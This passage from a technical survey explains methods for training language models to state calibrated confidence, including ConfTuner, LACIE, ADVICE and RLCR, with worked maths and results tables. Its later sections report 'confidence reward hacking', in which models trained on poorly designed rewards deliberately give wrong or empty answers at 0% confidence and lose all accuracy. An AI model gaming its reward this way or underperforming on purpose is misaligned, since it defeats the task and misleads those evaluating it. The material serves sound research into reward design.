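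They tested the method on two families of open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen family, probe labels worked better than labels based on measured accuracy, mainly because they ranked the answers better. According to the researchers, the model can learn to reproduce the probe's score more closely because that score reflects what the model's activations contain, while measured accuracy includes information that may not be available to the model. A version that assigns one label to each question did even better on questions from other domains.

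On MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so they would need correcting for a new kind of task. Each model also needs its own probe settings. Building the labels requires white-box access, whereas methods that count outputs can build theirs without it.

Neither the probe nor the trained model could detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently, which is probably the hardest problem for every method here. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" in all ten samples, labelling by agreement gives 100% confidence, while labelling by the share of correct samples gives 0%. The second label is right for that question, but it helps with new questions only if something in the model differs between consistent mistakes and consistent correct answers. Without such a difference, no label can teach the model to separate them, and training can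 at best lower its confidence on both.

*ConfTuner*, which proposes a different training method, criticizes this approach for relying on "heuristically generated uncertainty estimates" with limited effectiveness and generalizability. The criticism is fair for labels based on group accuracy or raw agreement, but less so for frequencies checked against held-out answers. Training may not need such estimates at all, because a model trained with a proper scoring rule can in principle learn its chance of being right from answers marked only right or wrong.

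## Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score can replace confidence labels, but it takes a number as input, whereas a language model produces probabilities for tokens. *ConfTuner*, a 2025 paper from the National University of Singapore, adapts the Brier score to tokens.

### The tokenized Brier score

Training on a question has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and then begins a line with "Confidence:".
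2. At that point the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program keeps only the tokens for the whole numbers from 0 to *N* and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Call the results $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_N$.
3. The program grades the answer, setting *y* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

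Token *i* stands for a confidence of *i*/*N*, so with *N* = 100 the token "70" means 70%. The squared difference is the Brier score the model would get for writing that number. The loss is the average of these scores, each weighted by $q_i$, the probability that the model writes that number. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" and gives probability 0.6 to "90" and 0.4 to "50". Its loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.59. Moving all the probability to "50" would reduce the loss to 0.25, and moving it all to "0" would reduce it to zero.

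Unlike the usual fine-tuning loss, this one penalizes a near miss only slightly more than the best number.

The paper's theorem is that the expected loss is lowest when all the probability lies on the token nearest the true chance of being right. Let that chance be *p*. By the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, writing token *i* costs on average

$$f_i = \left(\frac{i}{N} - p\right)^2 + p(1-p),$$

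and the expected loss is the sum of $q_i f_i$ over all the tokens. This is a weighted average of the $f_i$, and a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest member. The best the model can do is put all the weight on the smallest $f_i$, which belongs to the token whose value *i*/*N* is closest to *p*.

When an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and stating 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Spreading the probability over several tokens doesn't lower the loss. A model that writes "50" half the time and "90" the other half states 70% on average, but its expected loss is 0.25 because that is the expected loss for both numbers.

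The theorem is about averages over many outcomes, but a training set usually contains each question once, with one outcome. The loss on the training questions reaches zero if the model states 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one, so a model that memorized the outcomes would learn to give extreme numbers. To learn that its chance of being right is 70%, a model has to treat similar questions alike. ConfTuner trained small LoRA matrices for only two or three passes over the data, which limits memorization. The paper acknowledges that good calibration in practice also depends on data quality, model architecture and optimization details.

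### Results on five question sets

The developers trained three open models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, with one answer per question. SaySelf, one of the methods they compared, requires far more data. They tested the models on other HotpotQA questions and on four datasets not used in training: GSM8K, TriviaQA (general trivia), StrategyQA (questions that require unstated reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each cell gives the result before and after training.

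| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, average of other four | ECE, average of all five | AUROC, average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but very unevenly. After fine-tuning, Qwen still had an ECE of 0.42 on HotpotQA, its training set. It answered 29% of those questions correctly, so if its calibration error was all overconfidence, its stated confidence still averaged about 70%. On GSM8K its ECE barely changed (0.131 before, 0.130 after). The coarser confidence scale used to train Qwen (0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100) is unlikely to explain its weaker results, because Ministral was trained on the same scale and improved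 a great deal.

Lower ECE also didn't always come with better discrimination. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA fell by 0.44, mostly because it stated lower confidence overall, while its AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.74. On StrategyQA, Ministral's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but its AUROC stayed near chance, at 0.51. The largest gains in discrimination were Ministral's, from 0.52 to 0.79 on HotpotQA and from 0.51 to 0.74 on TriviaQA, followed by Llama's on GSM8K, from 0.50 to 0.70.

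Two comparisons on Llama suggest that much of the signal was available without this training. The first used the probability that the model, before this training, assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. Its average AUROC was 0.669, practically the same as ConfTuner's 0.674, but its ECE was 0.343. The second left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear layer on its final activations, which reached an AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131. Training the whole model did better than both, though its main benefit was that the model could write a usable confidence number in its text.

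The models lost some accuracy, mostly on StrategyQA, where Llama fell from 71% to 67% and Ministral from 68% to 62%. Elsewhere accuracy fell by at most three points, and Ministral gained more than five points on TruthfulQA. For Llama, the developers added an ordinary language-modeling loss to keep the model close to its original behavior, which reduced its HotpotQA ECE from 0.072 to 0.041. The same loss raised Ministral's HotpotQA ECE from 0.103 to 0.180, and they left it out for Ministral and Qwen. The main results use whichever version had the lower ECE for each model, so they look slightly better than they would with a single fixed recipe.

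Calibration also depended on the training questions. A Llama model trained on GSM8K was better calibrated on math than one trained on HotpotQA (ECE of 0.075 versus 0.128), but worse calibrated on HotpotQA (0.231 versus 0.041).

Reasoning models may state one confidence while they reason and another after the answer. ConfTuner trains only the second, and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* notes that the two can disagree as a result. For example, a user could see "around 85% sure" in the reasoning and then a final score of 60. The paper's own method rewrites both numbers in the training data.

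### From numbers to words, second attempts and routing

Many users would rather read "fairly sure" than "72%". ConfTuner tested whether models trained only on numerical confidence could instead state "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Average AUROC was 0.65 for Llama, 0.63 for Qwen and 0.66 for Ministral, compared with 0.57, 0.55 and 0.52 for the untrained models. The prompt gave the percentage range for each word, so the models mainly had to convert numbers into words rather than learn what the words meant. The transfer failed for Ministral on StrategyQA, where its AUROC was 0.50, but its numerical confidence was uninformative there too.

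In a freer test, the prompt only asked Llama to express its uncertainty, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, estimated the confidence the reply conveyed. The trained model wrote phrases such as "it's likely but not guaranteed". Its average ECE was 0.148 and its AUROC was 0.682, compared with 0.191 and 0.624 for the untrained model. The untrained model was much better calibrated in this test than when it had to give a percentage (ECE 0.277), so some of its overconfidence seems to come from the percentage format.

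The developers also used the confidence to decide when a model should reconsider. Qwen tried to improve each answer it had given less than 50% confidence. With ConfTuner's confidences, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA. With the untrained model's confidences, accuracy fell slightly on both. A model may not be able to improve an answer even when it correctly rates it as doubtful, and the gains with ConfTuner were small, about 13 more right answers out of 817 on TruthfulQA.

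Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model avoids that limit. Llama answered every question, and GPT-4o then redid the 100 to 400 answers with the lowest confidence. Choosing these by the trained model's confidence instead of the untrained model's improved the final accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and 5.5% on TruthfulQA for the same number of questions sent. This method uses only the order of the confidence scores, so badly calibrated scores would work equally well if they ranked the answers the same way. Calibration matters when the rule has a fixed threshold, such as "reconsider below 50%".

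ConfTuner can also train an open model to score the answers of a closed one, including GPT-4o's, which leaves the closed model itself unchanged.

### LACIE: training for a listener

A reply conveys confidence through its tone and detail, including invented detail, as well as through any number it states. For example, models sometimes support a wrong answer about a film by claiming to remember seeing it in the theater. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) argue in *LACIE* that earlier training methods dealt with explicit statements of confidence and ignored how a listener would interpret the whole reply. Their method instead trains the model on the listener's reaction.

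The training data came from a game between two copies of Mistral-7B. The "speaker" wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a program replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder. The "listener", prompted to pretend it knew nothing about the world, then judged from the phrasing alone whether to accept the answer. When the answer was left visible, the listener tended to accept it if it matched what the listener would have said itself. A response counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above the median of 0.66.

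The researchers then ranked the possible outcomes. For the capital of Australia, the order would be:

- "It's definitely Canberra" and "Maybe Sydney, but I'm really not sure" share first place, because the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
- "Canberra? I'm only guessing" comes next, because the listener rejects a right answer.
- "It's definitely Sydney" is last, because the listener accepts a wrong answer.

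They used this ranking to make 13,785 pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same question. They then trained on the pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. This training requires the grade and the listener's verdict, but no confidence labels.

Oddly, the ranking means that a fifth of the pairs teach the model to prefer a hesitant wrong answer to a hesitant right one, because rejecting the first is correct and rejecting the second is a mistake. The ranking also contains only yes-or-no outcomes, so unlike a proper scoring rule, it doesn't specify how confident the model should sound when its answer has a 70% chance of being right. LACIE mainly teaches the model to sound different when it is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

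The table shows results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions for three base models. Confidence here is the listener's probability of accepting the answer, not a number the speaker wrote.

| Speaker | AUROC | ECE | Share of accepted answers that are right | Replies without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 56% → 69% | 1% → 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.19 → 0.12 | 55% → 70% | 13% → 35% |
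| Llama3-70B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.27 → 0.14 | 58% → 84% | 13% → 33% |

As a control, the researchers trained the same models on pairs that ranked right answers above wrong ones, without taking the listener into account. The AUROCs were 0.58, 0.63 and 0.65, so the listener accounts for most of the gain in base models. It adds much less for one instruction-tuned model, the chat version of Llama3-8B, whose AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71 with the control training and to 0.72 with LACIE.

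The listener in this test is the same model that judged the training data, so a speaker could learn to influence that model without becoming clearer to anyone else. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore tested the replies on people too. Five crowd workers accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions, and the researchers excluded cases where a worker already knew the answer. The workers accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral-7B and 17 from the trained one, a reduction of 47%, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. The analysis covered only about 80 replies from each model, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that the original model got half of them right. The effect is large enough to be convincing in this setting, but its size could differ elsewhere.

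Training also made the base models decline to answer far more often, although no training example showed them declining, and their overall accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points. On the questions they did answer, accuracy was slightly higher than before, at 60%, 61% and 69%. The trained models were more likely to decline questions that the originals had got wrong. The original Mistral-7B had been right on 33% of the questions that the trained version declined, compared with 62% of the rest. For the 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 47% and 64%, so nearly half of its refusals replaced a right answer. The chat versions of Llama3 declined less than 10% of the time after training and lost little or no accuracy.

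The training partly carried over to TruthfulQA. The share of Mistral-7B's replies that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for the control. TruthfulQA counts replies such as "I don't know" as truthful, and the share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. The trained model can also be unpleasant when it is sure. It answered "December" with 100% confidence and added "Duh" when asked for the month of the Pearl Harbor attack.

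ConfTuner argues that using a model to judge how confident a reply sounds is inaccurate and introduces that model's bias. In its tests, Llama-3.1-8B trained with LACIE on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.108 for ConfTuner, and its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36% to 19%. The accuracy loss is serious. The ECE comparison is less fair, because it uses stated percentages and LACIE trains the wording of the whole reply. But LACIE also did poorly when the models had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low", with an average AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53.

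### ADVICE: making confidence depend on the answer

In one of ConfTuner's side experiments, Llama had to state its confidence before giving the answer. Average AUROC fell only from 0.674 to 0.643, and average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177, still better than the untrained model's 0.277. Since the stated confidence worked nearly as well before the answer existed, it must come largely from the question rather than from the particular answer it is supposed to be about.

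In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested whether a model's confidence depends on the answer it is given. They kept the question fixed, swapped in different answers, and compared the probabilities the model then gave to each confidence level. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on trivia, general knowledge and logic questions, most of the values were close to zero, so changing the answer usually had little effect on the model's confidence. The same was true when the researchers compared only right answers with wrong ones.

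They criticize earlier work, including ConfTuner, for reducing overconfidence without examining its cause, and they propose that this independence from the answer is a primary cause. Their training method is meant to remove it. They took 4,000 TriviaQA questions, kept those the model answered correctly, and sampled a wrong answer from the same model for each. This left 1,000 to 2,000 questions, depending on the model. The wrong answers were often plausible, such as London Victoria instead of London Waterloo for the station with the most platforms.

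Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the model's distributions over confidence levels after the right and the wrong answer, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ the average confidences. ADVICE adds up four losses:

- The usual language-modeling loss on the right answer, which protects the model's general ability.
- $\max(0,\; 0.6 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_+ \,\|\, P_-))$, which pushes the two distributions apart until their divergence reaches 0.6.
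- $\max(0,\; 1 - (\mu_+ - \mu_-))$, which makes sure that the right answer gets the higher confidence.
- $|1 - (\mu_+ + \mu_-)|$, which pushes the two averages to sum to 100%.

Suppose the model states 90% on average for "Canberra" and 80% for "Sydney". The third loss is 0.9 and the fourth is 0.7. If training moves the averages to 80% and 20%, the third falls to 0.4 and the fourth to zero.

Most of Gemma's improvement in calibration came from the second loss, the divergence term. With only the language-modeling loss, Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.23. Adding the divergence term reduced it to 0.09, and using all four losses reduced it to 0.06. For Llama, using all four losses did not give the best result on either test in this comparison. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.06 with the first two losses and 0.10 with all four.

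Seo and colleagues compared ADVICE with ConfTuner and with a combination of both. The table covers MMLU and LogiQA (a set of logic questions), neither of which was in the training data.

| Model and test | ECE, untrained | ECE, ConfTuner | ECE, ADVICE | ECE, both | AUROC, ConfTuner | AUROC, ADVICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
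| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, LogiQA | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LogiQA | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The researchers argue that ConfTuner may overfit its training questions, and Mistral's results partly support this. Its ECE with ConfTuner was 0.08 on TriviaQA but 0.36 on MMLU, no better than without training. They report that ADVICE did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on the new question sets, over four measures, but their published figures show 16. Eight of those come from Llama, for which they used the published ConfTuner model instead of retraining it on their own data. For Mistral and Gemma, where they did retrain ConfTuner, it had the higher AUROC on every test, including TriviaQA. So ADVICE is often better calibrated on new questions,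 but ConfTuner is better at separating right answers from wrong ones when both methods have the same training data. Combining the two methods helped in some cases and hurt in others.

After ADVICE training, accuracy either rose or stayed within half a point of the original. The researchers trained the models to state confidence as letter grades and whole numbers from 0 to 9, and calibration also improved when the models used words, decimals and percentages. For example, Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA with percentages fell from 0.27 to 0.07.

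Seo and colleagues checked whether the training had worked as intended by replacing the answer with meaningless padding. The original models still stated high confidence, while the trained models shifted towards the lowest levels. This is good evidence that the trained models' confidence depends on the answer, but weaker evidence that ignoring the answer was the main cause of overconfidence, because ConfTuner also reduces overconfidence, even when the model states its confidence before answering. Models may also gain little from considering the answer itself. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe on internal activations was good at identifying which questions a model could answer, but its AUROC was only about 0.65 when it compared right and wrong answers to the same question.

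The balanced pairs could also make the model underconfident on easy questions. Half the answers in ADVICE's training data are wrong, whatever the model's real accuracy, and if the model can't distinguish the two answers in a pair, the fourth loss pushes both confidences to 50%. On SciQ, a set of science questions that Gemma gets right more than 90% of the time, training raised its ECE from 0.05 to 0.14. With accuracy that high, an error of this size must come from underconfidence. The original model's ECE was low because it stated high confidence on questions it nearly always got right, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Training raised the AUROC to 0.73.

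ADVICE still trains the answer and the confidence together. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method, ORCE, that optimizes the two separately and then aligns their ordering.

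## Designing a reward for accuracy and calibration

Reinforcement learning can train a model's answer and its stated confidence together. The model writes both, a program grades the answer, and the model receives a single reward for both. The reward needs careful design because training can raise it by changing the answer as well as the confidence, and some rewards are highest when the answer is wrong.

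### Why rewarding calibration alone fails

The simplest calibration reward is the negative Brier score, −(*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, this reward works well when the answer is fixed, as it is for ConfTuner's loss. If training can also change the answer, the model can most easily get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

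Suppose a model answers "Canberra" and has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% earns an average reward of −0.21, while replying "banana, 0%" always earns 0. Once the model produces a few replies like "banana, 0%" by chance, their higher reward trains it to produce more of them.

Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further this way. Its accuracy fell from 63.0% to zero on HotpotQA and was also zero on the six other question sets. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its ECE and Brier score were both perfect.

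Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behavior *confidence reward hacking*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on four question sets with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the only reward. Accuracy was at most 0.03% in every group of questions.

One remedy is to apply the reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence. According to Damani and colleagues, *Rewarding Doubt*, a 2025 method by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, can preserve accuracy this way. The method uses a clipped logarithmic score. Clipping treats extreme confidences as slightly less extreme, which keeps the penalty finite but doesn't remove the incentive to answer wrongly. If confidence can range only from 1% to 99%, a certainly wrong answer given with 1% confidence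 has a penalty of 0.01, while an answer given with an honest 70% confidence has an average penalty of 0.61.

They tested this restriction with a Brier reward. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that a model already trained for accuracy may be a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other.

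### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues' own method, *RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), trains both at once. It adds a bonus of 1 for a right answer to the Brier reward:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

"Canberra, 70%" earns 0.91 if Canberra is right, and a wrong answer at 70% earns −0.49.

Let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right. The bonus is worth *p* on average, and the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is

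$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the second term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so stating a confidence of *p* earns the highest average reward. That average is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. Damani and colleagues prove these two results as their theorem for RLCR.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers "Canberra" and a 30% chance if it answers "Sydney". If it states those probabilities as its confidence, it earns an average reward of 0.36 for Canberra and 0.09 for Sydney. Answering "Banana" with 0% confidence earns 0. Answering "Sydney" with 90% confidence earns an average of 0.09 − (0.9 − 0.3)² = −0.27.

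Under RLCR, the same gain in accuracy adds more reward when the model is already likely to be right. If only correctness counts, raising the chance of a right answer by five percentage points always adds 0.05 to the average reward. Under RLCR, it adds less than 0.01 when the chance rises from 5% to 10% and about 0.09 when it rises from 90% to 95%. The model always has an incentive to improve, but the incentive is weak on questions it almost always gets wrong.

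### When a wrong answer pays better

The guarantee depends on the size of the bonus relative to the calibration term. If the calibration term counts double, the reward is *y* − 2(*q* − *y*)², and honest confidence earns

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p - 1).$$

This is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.3 it is −0.12, compared with 0.09 under RLCR. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so it does better on average than an honest attempt whenever *p* is below 0.5.

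The logarithmic score has the same problem when the bonus is 1. Honest confidence then earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative below about *p* = 0.648. The table shows the average reward for honest confidence under five rewards. In every column, a certainly wrong answer at 0% earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Doubled Brier plus bonus | Log plus bonus | Brier only |
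|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

A model could also give up only some of the time, but this is never the best strategy. For example, if it can answer a question with an 80% chance of being right, it could write nonsense in half its replies and state 40% confidence in every reply, which would be perfectly calibrated. However, for any proper scoring rule, the curve of honest reward against *p* is convex, so the reward is highest at either zero effort or full effort. The incentive is therefore to try fully on questions above the threshold and not at all on questions below it.

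For a general weight *k* on the Brier term, giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*. That threshold is 75% for *k* = 4, 50% for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 1. Overstating or understating confidence by an amount *d* lowers the expected reward by *kd*², so a higher weight pushes the model more strongly towards calibration. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the highest at which giving up never earns more than trying.

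### Three conditions for a safe reward

Damani and colleagues' theorem covers rewards that add a fixed bonus to a scoring rule. Tan and colleagues consider a larger family, in which a right answer earns *f*(*q*), a wrong answer earns *g*(*q*), and both can depend on the stated confidence in any smooth way. They call such a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Higher stated confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
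- Whatever the true chance of being right, stating that chance earns the most on average.
- When the stated confidence is honest, a better chance of being right earns more on average.

The second condition is the definition of a proper scoring rule, and the researchers prove that it implies the first. The third is the one that protects accuracy, and there is a simple way to check it. Suppose *p* rises slightly and the stated confidence rises with it. More answers are now right, and each answer that changes from wrong to right adds *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). The change in stated confidence itself has almost no effect on the average reward, because honest confidence was already at the maximum. The slope of the honest reward is therefore

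$$f(p) - g(p).$$

The first condition means that *f* rises and *g* falls as stated confidence increases, so their difference is smallest at zero confidence. A proper reward is therefore safe if a right answer stated at 0% confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets this condition, because both answers earn 0. Doubling the Brier term breaks it, because the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one 0. With the logarithmic score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough to meet the condition. Damani and colleagues reach the same condition for their narrower family. Their printed proof has sign errors and omits a term, but its conclusion is correct.

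Tan and colleagues' theorem also shows how to construct every safe reward. Choose any function *s*(*q*) that is never negative, and let the two rewards change with stated confidence at the rates

$$f'(q) = (1-q)\,s(q), \qquad g'(q) = -q\,s(q),$$

starting from values that satisfy *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0). The rates have to be integrable near zero so that both starting values are finite. At 80% confidence, for example, a slight increase in stated confidence costs a wrong answer four times as much as it gains a right one. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the gain and loss cancel exactly at honest confidence.

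If *s* is always zero, the reward does not depend on the stated confidence. This is the ordinary reward for correctness, and it meets the conditions only weakly because every stated confidence earns the same reward. If *s* is positive everywhere, honest confidence is the only optimum.

Models usually state confidence as a whole percentage, so they may not be able to state the exact optimum. Tan and colleagues prove that the best choice is then the available value just above or just below the true chance.

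The choice of *s* also determines whether the reward penalizes overstating or understating confidence more. A constant *s* of 2 gives RLCR, which penalizes both equally. The reward penalizes overstating more if *s* rises with confidence, and understating more if *s* falls. Tan and colleagues define a spectrum from overconfident to underconfident rewards, with a parameter that controls how uneven the penalties are. The reward at the underconfident end, which they call the Brier-log hybrid, has *f*(*q*) = *q* and *g*(*q*) = *q* + ln(1 − *q*).

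The table gives the average reward lost when the true chance is 70% and the model states 90% or 50%. The third and fifth rows each come from the middle of one side of the spectrum, with the parameter set to 4.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
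| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |

All of these rewards except the correctness reward have the same optimum, which is to answer as well as possible and state the true chance of being correct. The uneven penalties matter only when a model can't tell exactly what that chance is, as is usually the case. They then determine whether it is better to overstate or understate it.

In some uses a developer may want the model to give up on doubtful questions. Tan and colleagues propose setting a threshold by subtracting *f*(*t*) from the reward for right answers and *g*(*t*) from the reward for wrong ones, where *t* is the threshold. This doesn't produce the intended behavior. Applied to RLCR with a threshold of 50%, it gives the plain Brier reward plus 0.25, so giving up earns more than any attempt that is less than certain. They prove that, above the threshold, the average reward rises with the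 chance of being right, but they don't compare that reward with what a model earns by giving up entirely. Doubling the Brier term in RLCR sets the threshold at 50%.

### Does the hacking happen in practice?

A reward that favors wrong answers does harm only if training leads the model to give those answers. Tan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B. One of their question sets, HotpotQA-Modified, leaves out two randomly chosen source paragraphs per question. If a missing paragraph contained a needed fact, the model has to rely on what it learned in earlier training. Another set, DeepMath-103K, consists of difficult math problems. The table gives accuracy after training on each set.

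| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% | 51.1% |
| Doubled Brier plus bonus | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| Log plus bonus | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 64.4% | 33.1% |

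The results on HotpotQA-Modified fit the theory well. The doubled Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The log reward, which has the higher threshold, reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. Near the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On the original HotpotQA, the same two rewards did almost no harm. The model got about two thirds of those questions right, so many of them were probably above both thresholds. On DeepMath, the two rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level, even though the correctness reward reached 53% on the easy problems. A likely reason is that accuracy is lower early in training. If most questions start below the threshold, the model can learn to give up on everything before it becomes good enough for trying to have a higher expected reward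 than giving up.

The theory doesn't predict every result. On the hard problems in BigMath, a fourth set, the model trained for correctness was right 32.3% of the time. The doubled Brier term should have favored giving up on many of these problems, but the model trained with it was still right 31.9% of the time. Training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, and this model may not have produced enough low-confidence wrong answers to learn to give up.

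Damani and colleagues also found that a log reward caused a collapse in one setting but not another. In a toy task, their 7-billion-parameter model was shown up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also decline by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log reward, it declined on nearly every question and got none right. With RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. In this task, even a good guess usually has a chance of being right that is well below the log reward's threshold.

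The same log reward showed no sign of hacking when they trained on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. The choice of test may also matter, because all the HotpotQA questions used to measure accuracy included the paragraphs needed to answer them. A model that had learned to give up only when a paragraph was missing could still have done well on these questions.

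When a model gives up on the hardest questions, its calibration scores improve, and Tan and colleagues warn that its overall accuracy can still rise during training. The failure is therefore easy to overlook, but comparing the model's accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained only for correctness would reveal it.

A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. In most cases, as Tan and colleagues report, accuracy under their safe rewards was largely similar to accuracy under the correctness reward, but the Brier-log hybrid reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems, 20 points lower. Part of this loss may come from the hybrid giving even less incentive than RLCR to improve on difficult questions. A model never gains by giving up under the hybrid, but for unlikely answers its reward for honest confidence is only about half of RLCR's.

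The spectrum of rewards worked roughly as intended. On BigMath, the correctness reward produced the most overconfident model, a reward near the overconfident end of the spectrum produced a slightly less overconfident one, and both RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The trend was similar on the other question sets and with two other small models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format.

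### Deriving the reward from penalties for wrong answers

The same family of rewards follows from a different starting point. The paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature in 2026, proposes a scoring rule for tests that allow a model to decline. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold announced in advance. Answering then earns

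$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first used this rule directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on math problems, stating a randomly chosen threshold in the prompt for each one. The model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold, and it declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

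They then had the model state a confidence instead, and a program treated the question as declined if that confidence was below the threshold *t*. This let them compute the average reward over all thresholds instead of choosing one at random. Before averaging, they rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns 2*t* − 1. The rescaling keeps the best decision at each threshold the same but prevents the penalty from growing without limit.

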